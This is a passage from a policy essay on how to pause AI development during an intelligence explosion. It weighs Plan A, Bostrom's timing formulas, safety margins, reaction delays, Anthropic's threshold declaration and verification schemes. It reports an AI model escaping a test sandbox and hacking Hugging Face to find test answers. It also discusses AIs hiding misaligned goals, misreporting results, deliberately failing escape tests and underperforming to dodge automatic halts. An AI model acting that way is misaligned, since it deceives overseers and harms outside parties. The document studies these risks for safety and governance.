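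There is already some evidence that containment is hard. Kokotajlo describes an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment by exploiting previously unknown security flaws, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Plan A's data centres would be much more secure than that test environment, but the AIs inside them would also be much better at hacking. One reader of the scenario doubted that people could stay in charge with millions of human-level AIs around for a decade. The reply was that if containment doesn't work at top-expert level, people should pause at whatever lower level it works at.

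The ceiling could also fail gradually. Another reader imagined a company publishing a method that made its AI feel smoother to use and slightly smarter, though the standard tests didn't detect the improvement. Competitors would copy the method before regulators had worked out whether it broke the rules. After many such steps, AI could be well above the agreed level without anyone having clearly broken the rules. This reader doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

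Plan A avoids part of Dickens's objection because the countries set up the means to pause several years before they need it. The upheaval still happens, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037. But by then governments only have to keep an existing agreement, and the public receives a share of the new wealth. This suggests that when to agree on a pause and at what level to pause are separate choices. Someone who accepts Dickens's political argument could want the agreement now and still want to pause at expert level.

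Plan A's countries cannot take as long as they like. Alexander points out that arms control agreements often collapse. The New START nuclear treaty lasted until 2026, but the deal with Iran barely survived two years. Each country might also have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion. Training also gets cheaper, so eventually somebody could build dangerous AI with ordinary academic equipment. Because of these dangers, Plan A continues AI progress when Plan S would stop it.

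According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the Plan A team puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5–20%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of the odds of adoption since the scenario came out. Even if governments do adopt the plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which the summary compares to the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette. He supports Plan A because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

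### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom argues for moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He starts from the deaths that would occur during a delay, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. But people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the number of years to wait is:

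wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year), and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). In this formula, r is the speed of safety progress, not the returns to research effort. If a year of work removes half of the remaining risk, r is ln 2, or about 0.69. When the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now.

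| Chance that launching now kills everyone | Wait if work removes 10% of the remaining risk a year | Wait if it removes 50% a year | Wait if it removes 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The waits are longest when the risk is high and safety work is slow. In the first column, whenever waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch under the formula is when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone. At that point, another year's delay would take more expected years of life from existing people than it would save. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that even a very long delay can be worthwhile to someone who counts future generations, if it makes extinction less likely. In *Full speed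 ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

The case for pausing late comes from Bostrom's more detailed model, in which safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have the real system, because they can test it directly, change it and use it to help with the research. He expects a very productive period of weeks to months, about another year of fast progress, several years at roughly the old pace, and then very slow progress. In the model, the best pause usually lasts a few months to a few years. With safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it fails.

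This option is the riskiest if AI can move quickly from human-level to superhuman. Bostrom's models treat the launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that real deployment might be gradual. But an intelligence explosion can happen inside a company before any launch if the company lets the system do AI research. Pausing deployment alone would not prevent this. The company would also have to stop using the system to improve itself, just when doing so was most valuable.

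Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause by using its lead over competitors to take more precautions. He says any lead the front-runner has today is only a few months. Dickens doubts that a company would use even that. Pausing would mean a certain loss of profits and perhaps of its lead, while continuing would risk a catastrophe that might not happen, and the company would be under strong pressure to convince itself that continuing was safe.

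### Whether AI would help safety research enough

Plan A and Bostrom's plan both rely on AI at the stopping level to do a lot of useful safety research. Dickens objects that AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up capability research, and would probably be better at the latter. Capability gains are easy to measure, and AI has improved most at tasks with measurable results, such as mathematics and coding.

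AI's poor results on open-ended research, described earlier, support this. But in TasteVal, AI was only about three months behind on tasks whose scoring method it couldn't see, so safety research might not lag for long.

A simple calculation shows how much a lag would matter. Suppose that, at today's pace, making superintelligence safe would take 20 years of research and building it would take 10. If AI makes safety research a times as fast and capability research b times as fast, then safety is ready in time only if people pause capability research for at least:

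pause needed = (20 ÷ a) − (10 ÷ b) years

| Speed-up of safety research | Speed-up of capability research | Time to superintelligence without a pause | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 50 times | 50 times | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 10 times | 50 times | 10 weeks | 22 months |
| 25 times | 10 times | 1 year | None |

The 20 and 10 years are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, superintelligence still comes before the safety work is finished, however large the speed-up, but the necessary pause gets much shorter. Even if AI speeds up capability research five times as much as safety research, the pause needed is 22 months, compared with ten years without AI's help.

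So Dickens's point about measurability does not show that AI's help is worthless during a pause. It is a stronger argument about getting the pause started, because people would have only ten weeks to stop before AI reached superintelligence. The calculation also assumes that capability research stops completely during the pause. But the AI Futures Project thinks alignment probably cannot be solved without some progress in algorithms, so some of that research might continue.

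People would also have to rely on safety research done by AIs that might themselves be misaligned. Kokotajlo worries about failures that become obvious only when it is too late, because a capable AI could realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide the difference. Current models already misreport results for simpler reasons, as both agents did in Epoch AI's experiment.

Plan A deals with this in stages. At first, people contain the AIs and use them mainly on work they can check. An example might be trying to get past a monitor, where success is easy to see. Meanwhile, they try to make the AIs honest enough for harder research. Only then do they give vast numbers of AIs questions whose answers people can't easily check. Safety research is therefore probably slowest at the start of the pause, when people trust the AIs least, whereas Bostrom expects an early burst.

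### How much a few years near human level would change

A single company might be able to run more than one million automated researchers. Even one million would do 250,000 researcher-years of safety work in three months, as much as 1,000 people would do in 250 years. This is the strongest argument for a short pause, and it fits Bostrom's view that the first weeks and months are the most valuable.

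Kokotajlo thinks three months is far too short, because adding researchers can't speed up every part of the work. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, find out what went wrong and restart training with a different design. Some safety measures might also make each training run longer. He expects the work to take more than a year, and probably much more if people can't yet trust the AIs. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy human-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years.

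How much a three-year pause near human level would reduce the overall risk depends mostly on how fast safety work goes. If the risk starts at 50% and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, three years would lower it only to 36%. If each year removes half, the risk falls to about 6%, and if each year removes nine tenths, it falls to 0.05%.

If progress comes in the burst Bostrom expects, most of the benefit would arrive within those three years. Kokotajlo thinks three years might be enough once people have AIs they can trust, but they could spend all three getting to that point. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism fits the first case best, or something worse. The three-year figure is also little help in deciding what to do when time is up. If AIs have learned to pass the safety tests without being safe, measured risk could fall steadily while the real risk stayed the same. Plan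 A therefore lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

### Leaving a margin below the danger

None of these plans can identify exactly where AI becomes too dangerous to control. That point might come well after AI matches top experts, or before, since a system can be superhuman at hacking while still poor at research. Stopping at the best guess of where it lies would give about a 50% chance of having already passed it.

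How far below that guess to stop depends on how bad each mistake would be. Stopping too early means doing without some useful capability, while stopping too late could be catastrophic. If each doubling of software quality past the danger point costs C, and each doubling short of it costs c, the expected cost is lowest at the level where:

chance of already being past the danger point = c ÷ (c + C)

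If going too far is 19 times as bad as stopping too early, the chance of going too far should be 1 in 20. Suppose the best guess is that danger begins ten doublings after AI fully automates AI research, with uncertainty around that guess following a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Where to stop |
|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 6.7 doublings after full automation |
| 4 doublings | 3.4 doublings after |
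| 6 doublings | At about full automation |

The best guess is the same in every row, but greater uncertainty lowers the stopping level by almost seven doublings. If the uncertainty were any larger, people would have to stop before full automation. They would also need to subtract from the stopping level any progress AI makes while the halt takes effect. If a catastrophe would be much more than 19 times as bad as stopping early, the margin should be wider still.

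The best argument for stopping earlier than Plan A does is that Plan A leaves too little margin below the point where people lose control. One reader of the scenario thought this was crazy, and wanted to pause general AI immediately but continue with narrow uses such as drug development. Today's uncertainty is large, and the range between full automation and top-expert AI in every field could be only a few doublings.

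The size of the margin can change as people learn more. They could first agree to stop at a low level, then raise it one step at a time as AIs try hard to escape or sabotage their monitors in tests and fail. Plan A's shared ceiling could work like this if governments raised it only after such tests, not on fixed dates. But an AI might deliberately fail a test of its ability to escape, so its failure should narrow the margin only as far as people have reason to think it was really trying.

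## Getting from a warning sign to a halt in time

The safety margin people need below the danger point depends partly on how long they take to stop. AI keeps improving while they run tests, agree on what the results mean, make a decision and shut down the work. Reaction time is the sum of these four delays, and even a short delay can be dangerous if software is improving quickly.

### How far AI gets during the delay

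The overshoot is the number of times software efficiency multiplies between the warning and the halt. If efficiency doubles at a steady rate:

overshoot = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose it takes 24 days to get from a warning sign to a halt. Efficiency would grow fourfold in that time if it doubled every 12 days, and about 4,000-fold if it doubled every 2 days.

| Delay | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 12 days | Doubling every 2 days |
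|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.01 times | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 week | 1.04 times | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| 24 days | 1.13 times | 4 times | About 4,000 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | Nearly 200 times | Over a trillion times |

At today's pace, less than one doubling happens in three months, so a procedure that takes that long does little harm. In the earlier illustration, where r is 1.39, the next doubling takes 12 days after the first nine and about two days after the first fifteen. Those two points are only about six weeks apart, so a procedure that was fast enough at the first would be too slow by the second.

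The formula also understates the overshoot if progress is accelerating. Suppose the next doubling takes 12 days and each one after that takes 76% as long as the last. A 24-day delay then gives an overshoot of about 5, compared with 4 at a steady pace, but a 45-day delay gives more than 300, compared with 13. Once the next doubling takes only two days, that doubling and all later ones fit into just over eight days, so during a 24-day delay AI would keep improving until it hit some limit that the formula leaves out.

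With the same numbers, a company that has left a margin of three doublings has 28 days to stop if the next doubling takes 12 days, and less than five days if that doubling takes two. The company should plan for the pace it expects at the stopping level, which could be much faster than the pace when it writes the plan.

Efficiency can overshoot during the delay even if capability does not, because researchers may find better methods without using them in a model. Anyone who later restarted development could use those methods immediately, so a halt should cover the research as well as the training runs.

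### Where the time goes

Tests can be very slow. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, for example, came 13 months after the change. Even a dramatic event can take days to trace. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, according to Chan and colleagues. Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack on its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

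Agreeing on what the evidence means can take even longer. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by 15 July 2026 METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, and Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later. The question had been open for 118 days. If efficiency were doubling every 12 days, it would double nearly ten times in that period, enough to cross the whole band in the illustration.

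The Hugging Face attack led to similar uncertainty. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the attack may have crossed that threshold, but that OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. Such a pledge is of little use if people can't agree whether its condition has been met.

The decision to halt depends on who has the authority to make it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, after a risk assessment, whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies would create much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it. This extra check is sensible, but it would further delay a halt if research continued in the meantime.

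Switching off a single model may be the quickest part of a halt. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out that OpenAI could do this because the model was still on its own servers. If a model copied itself to computers elsewhere, no single organisation might have a reliable way to shut it down.

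Stopping a whole research programme takes much more work, because the company has to find and shut down many training runs, experiments and agents. It could measure how long this takes by holding an unannounced drill and timing it from the alarm until the last process stops. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare emergency plans and run war games, which could measure how long decisions involving several organisations take.

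### What Anthropic's threshold triggered

Anthropic's declaration is the best real test so far of a threshold fixed in advance. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition applies if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice the earlier rate, AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

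If AI progress doubles in speed, two years of progress happen in one. For example, if better algorithms and more compute used to increase effective compute ninefold a year, they would then increase it about 81-fold.

Counting expected progress makes an earlier warning possible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Zinner traces how Anthropic's position changed in its filings for selling shares to the public:

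- On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The company did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check whether the declaration came too early or too late.

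The declaration did not trigger a halt. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better internal searches for ways around its safeguards. These measures could make further research safer but would not slow it down. Two days after the declaration, Zinner reported that the company was still "evaluating the implications" and had promised further reports.

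Outside review might not stop anything in time either. When models cross the threshold and Anthropic leaves important information out of its public risk report, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The reviewer gets it within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. If efficiency were doubling every 12 days, those 37 days would allow an overshoot of more than eightfold. The reports come out every three to six months. At ten times today's pace, AI would cross the band in 53 days, so it could do so between two reports.

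Anthropic promises to delay development in one situation, when it has or will soon have a model above the threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was under control, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In other cases, such as a close race, it would only "strongly consider" pausing.

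Anthropic's earlier policies went further, but the third version, from February 2026, turned some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the new version for dropping a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding.

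Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it leaves the threshold as a warning that nobody has to act on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's original filing that it will not pace development on its own.

### What governments have halted so far

Governments can act quickly against a released product. According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI also had to delay the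 full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities.

These actions controlled who could use the models but did not require either company to stop training new ones, as a pause in an intelligence explosion would have to. Cutting off foreign nationals' access might still slow research if it applied to a company's own staff. But if sales were blocked, a company could give the spare chips to its research agents, which would speed research up.

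The US National Security Agency (NSA) came closer to halting research in December. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a New York Times report that the agency wanted the research to continue only in a small team working with it. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause.

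| Case | What it affected | How fast it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, June | Access to two released models | Anthropic suspended both for several weeks after an order issued on a Friday |
| Restrictions on GPT-5.6 | The release of a new model | Took effect before the full release |
| OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, July | One internal research model | Days passed before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests |
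| Anthropic's threshold, November | Safety measures, with no halt | Eight days from "may imminently meet" to "met" |
| NSA request, December | Research in one field at two companies | No announced pause by 5 December |

No government stopped a company from using AI to improve AI in any of these cases. The June order suggests that legal power over a product can be used to act within days, and the NSA's request suggests that officials may have to rely on persuasion when the work is internal to a company. Two cases are too few to say how a government would act in an emergency, especially if it had prepared an order in advance.

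### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They said companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

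The open letter had 1,224 signatories when it came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The total later passed 1,300. Both companies endorsed the letter.

The letter's signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this helped it attract so many signatures, because people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary can still want the option. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that only about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at a higher rate. The letter is good evidence that some of the people closest to the work don't think their companies could slow down alone, but it isn't evidence of how likely an intelligence explosion is.

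Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to the suggestion that buying time for security measures and oversight would be enough, because he thinks neither could contain self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, people would have to slow AI down well before it became superintelligent, and taking a few weeks to react might be far too slow.

The Institute for Progress assessed the letter's claims that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to pace is a good response. It found some empirical support for the first claim. The other two rest more on qualitative arguments, but it could not rule them out. It also thought full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had probably doubled makes this outcome less likely than it seemed in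 the summer, though it doesn't show how much further progress would accelerate.

The institute does not think the evidence justifies slowing down now. It supports preparation partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres. In its version of pacing, experts first decide which automated research would be too dangerous and set thresholds for it. If a company crosses one, the government encourages it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making AI safer.

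Its 23 recommendations are mostly about preparing to do this. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI. CAISI would place staff inside AI companies and write guidelines for managing very rapid progress. These staff could save time because they would already know the companies' projects and could see problems early.

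However, crossing one of the institute's thresholds would only prompt people to consider moving resources. That might be fast enough if efficiency were doubling every few months, but if it were doubling every two days, someone would need to have made the decision before the threshold was crossed.

### Fixing the threshold and letting a panel declare it

Agreeing on thresholds in advance shortens the argument about what the evidence means. The Institute for Progress adds that this can help people compromise, because someone who doubts that an explosion will happen loses little by agreeing to act if it does. Its example thresholds, which it does not offer as actual proposals, include a certain increase in capability within a set time, harm from misaligned AI above some level, and an AI system finding an efficient attack on a major encryption method.

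December's cryptography findings show how hard it would be to apply the encryption example. Anthropic and OpenAI found real weaknesses, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms. An outsider could not tell from their statement whether the findings had crossed such a threshold. A workable rule would have to specify who sees the confidential evidence, how serious a weakness must be to count, and how long the experts have to decide.

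Under one proposal, a panel of leading experts would draw on technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic data to decide whether an intelligence explosion was beginning. If the panel declared that it was, the United States would keep an earlier promise to pause its most advanced AI development for a month. It would use that month to hold an international convention on how to govern what came next. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates.

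This would turn a gradual change into a definite event that politicians could prepare for. It would also pause development when AI was good enough to help with the negotiations but before one country was far ahead. However, the panel could take too long to decide. The promise to pause would have to take effect as soon as the panel made its declaration, because AI might be deep into an intelligence explosion by the time delegates met. A one-month pause would use up about an eighth of the United States' lead over China, which the Institute for Progress estimates at eight months. The plan is more useful if AI takes months rather than days to go from human-level to superhuman.

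### Stopping automatically

A company could avoid waiting for a human decision by programming its systems to suspend research automatically when certain measurements crossed a limit. People would then investigate while the work was stopped. Only an automatic halt could stop research within hours without anyone having to be available and willing to order it.

False alarms are the main problem. Suppose a company checks for an explosion every week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false halt is about 41%. If there is a 10% chance that an explosion starts that year, and the checks catch 95% of explosions, only about 15% of alarms would be real.

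Requiring two tests to agree would help a lot if their errors were independent. About 95% of alarms would then be real, though the company would miss nearly 10% of explosions, up from 5% with one test. Tests that use the same benchmarks are likely to make the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

A company could tolerate more false alarms if each halt were short and easy to reverse. In the example with one test, if every false alarm stopped research for three days, the company would lose less than two days of research a year on average. After three days, it could let research restart automatically or keep it stopped until someone approved a restart. The second rule is safer in a fast explosion, because a slow investigation would prolong the halt without adding to the overshoot. The bigger danger with repeated false alarms is that staff might raise the limits or switch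 off the system.

An AI that knew about the system might also try to avoid triggering it, for example by doing badly on tests. Measurements it can't easily control, such as the amount of compute research agents use, would make this harder.

### Limiting the speed of progress

A cap on growth, one of the options that Chan and colleagues suggest, keeps the doubling time from getting too short, so each day of delay adds less overshoot. If a government needs three months to react and wants to overshoot by no more than one doubling, it should allow at most one doubling every three months. That is still faster than today's pace, taken earlier to be one doubling every 4.5 months.

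The limit's biggest advantage over a threshold is that it would apply even when nobody had noticed any danger. The Institute for Progress says that pacing automated research could still allow much faster progress than today's, while preventing a jump as large as Claude Mythos from happening every day.

A limit on the pace of AI progress is hard to enforce because that pace is hard to measure. METR's estimates of the recent acceleration varied so widely with its assumptions that a regulator could not reliably tell whether a company had kept to a limit of twice the old pace. Companies might also save up better methods and use them all as soon as the next period began. The limit would have to cover unreleased models and probably the methods themselves.

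### Asking for approval before going further

A slow decision increases the overshoot when research can continue until someone stops it, but only holds up the research when the company needs approval first. Chan and colleagues suggest having independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally.

Mandatory reviews could be a strong safeguard if progress came in large, recognisable steps, such as new training runs. If every doubling needed a 30-day review, ten doublings would take at least 300 days, however fast the research was. Reviews would work less well if AI researchers improved an existing model through thousands of small changes. No reviewer could approve each one, so the rule would need to limit how far a model could improve before the next review. Deciding when a company had reached that limit would raise the measurement problem again.

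Reviewers would also be under strong pressure to approve. A delay would obviously hurt the company, but nobody would see the catastrophe it might have prevented. One way to reduce this pressure is to decide in advance what evidence is required and to stop the company from choosing its reviewers.

### Suspending particular research

Suspending particular research workloads would leave most of a company's business running. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data centre operators and AI companies prepare ways to do this as part of their emergency procedures. For example, they could stop agents from improving training methods while customers kept using the released models.

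People might be willing to do this earlier and on weaker evidence, because it would cost less than closing a data centre. The spare chips could then serve customers or help with safety research, as the Institute for Progress proposes.

It is difficult to tell which work to halt. An agent designing a better AI and an agent helping a customer write software may look much the same to a data centre operator, because both run on an existing model. The Institute for Progress adds that it may be impossible in principle to verify whether further training is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Companies could label their research jobs before an emergency and let inspectors check the labels, but a company that wanted to evade a halt could mislabel them. An operator with any doubt about which jobs to stop would have to stop a wider range of work.

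### Preventing abuse of the power to halt

Any government that can halt AI research quickly can also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. The June order shows the risk of leaving the grounds vague, since the Commerce Department could restrict two of Anthropic's products without saying publicly what the danger was. The department may have had good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders had little way to tell a real emergency from unfair treatment.

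The Institute for Progress's conditions for any policy include not creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies, and not putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Applying the same published thresholds to every leading company would help meet both conditions, though companies would also know exactly how far they could go.

Reviewing the decision after the halt begins could protect against abuse without slowing the response. For instance, an official might be able to stop research immediately for three days but need a court or an independent panel to extend the halt. If research could continue until the review was over, a company would have a reason to prolong the review.

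## Keeping the pause in force and ending it

A pause that comes in time may have to last for months or years, and anyone who secretly kept working during it would gain a lead. The people running the pause also need a safe way to end it, because chips and ideas accumulate while it lasts.

### What has to stop, and how others could check

A pause has to cover experiments and the search for better methods as well as big training runs. It may also have to cover chip factories, which would otherwise keep adding to the supply of chips.

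| Activity | How others could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Record what each data centre's chips do, and repeat random pieces of the declared work | A run spread over many small sites |
| Experiments | Keep the same records for smaller jobs | Experiments disguised as work for customers |
| Research into algorithms | Check which AI models the researchers use, interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Ideas that take little compute to find |
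| Chip supply | Inspect factories and follow chips to their data centres | Chips that someone hid before the pause |

Chips are the easiest of these to check because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Ideas are the hardest because a researcher can remember them and take them elsewhere.

### A pause by one company

A single company could pause immediately, without verifying what other companies were doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) accepts this but says that such a pause would achieve much less than a joint one. The other companies would carry on, so the pause would change which company was in front.

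The pause would be useful only until a rival caught up. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated in May that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, and the Institute for Progress has since put the gap at eight months. The leading company's nearest competitor is probably fewer months behind than that.

Such a lead would also disappear faster during an intelligence explosion. If a company is three months ahead at today's pace, and its rivals are moving ten times as fast by the time it pauses, they will catch up in about nine days. So a company pausing alone would have to end its pause soonest at the capability level where it would most want to pause.

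### Anthropic's conditional offer

In the same essay, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. Anthropic expects that it would slow or stop its own development if other leading companies had done so and there were systems for verifying this.

This statement describes what Anthropic expects to do, which is weaker than a promise, and it depends on systems nobody has yet built. It is still useful because Anthropic, which says it can't stop alone, has now named the conditions under which it would stop, and outsiders can hold it to them. The conditions are demanding, though. Anthropic thinks several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and that those terms would have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

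Anthropic also thinks cheating would be harder to detect than in earlier arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. Whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Countries took decades to build the equipment and trust needed to verify limits on missiles. Goldstein calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

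Adding companies makes the pause more useful but also more fragile. If each of five companies had a 90% chance of keeping to it for a year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would do so would be 59%. In practice the decisions would be linked, because each company would be more likely to break the pause if it suspected the others of breaking it. A government could help a lot by inspecting the companies in its own country and punishing cheating. It has no such power over companies abroad, so a pause that lasts longer than one country's lead needs an agreement between states.

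### How states could check on each other

The most detailed account of the methods comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In their scheme, each state declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. The other side then has to establish four things:

1. The chips really did the work that the state declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
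3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. The state has no large data centres that it left out.

A cheat needs to evade only one of these checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check will catch it. For example, perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not detect a secret one.

Baker and colleagues find six ways to do the checking, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

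- **Features inside the chips** can produce signed records of the code and data that a chip has used.
- **Network taps** copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors compare with the declared work.
- **Sensors** measure things like power use, to show whether the chips did more than the state declared.
- **Whistleblower programmes** give staff a safe way to report violations, and perhaps a reward.
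- **Interviews** could expose inconsistencies in what staff say.
- **National intelligence agencies** can look for violations without the other side's cooperation.

Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 60% chance of catching a violation would together have a 94% chance. But whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all rely on somebody inside knowing about the violation, so a small and loyal team could defeat all three.

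Automating AI research would make such a team easier to assemble. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A company whose AI does the research might need only a few leaders and the people who build and maintain its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest training AIs that do engineering work to report violations, but the people running a secret project could try to remove that training.

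Some AI chips already have security features suitable for verification, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar features in other chips, and millions of insecure chips might need replacing. Separate devices are more practical because technicians can attach them to existing equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could within a few years with a serious effort.

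States will also refuse inspections that let rivals steal their models. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. When a state does AI work, its equipment produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, that can later be used to check that the data haven't changed but doesn't reveal them. The state later brings the data to the neutral site. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result of that test.

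Engineers have since worked out more of the design. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a version in which network taps collect the evidence and computers with no outside connection examine random samples of it, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on what a minimum version needs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that such equipment might confirm. One of them, that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed agreed tests, bears directly on an intelligence explosion.

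A much cruder check could start sooner. Inspectors could visit data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). This would show whether the chips had stayed in place, but not what they were being used for.

All these methods work best on large, slow projects. Baker and colleagues aim to verify work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months provide about 11 million chip-hours. A company with a million chips could match that in 11 hours, using about 1.5% of its monthly computing, which could easily fall within a power sensor's margin of error. Verification designed to catch someone training a forbidden model over several months could therefore miss a burst of AI research inside a declared data centre. To stop an intelligence explosion,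 inspectors would need continuous records of what the chips were doing, and someone would have to examine them within days.

### Plan A's scheme of mutual inspection

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China inspect each other. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter.

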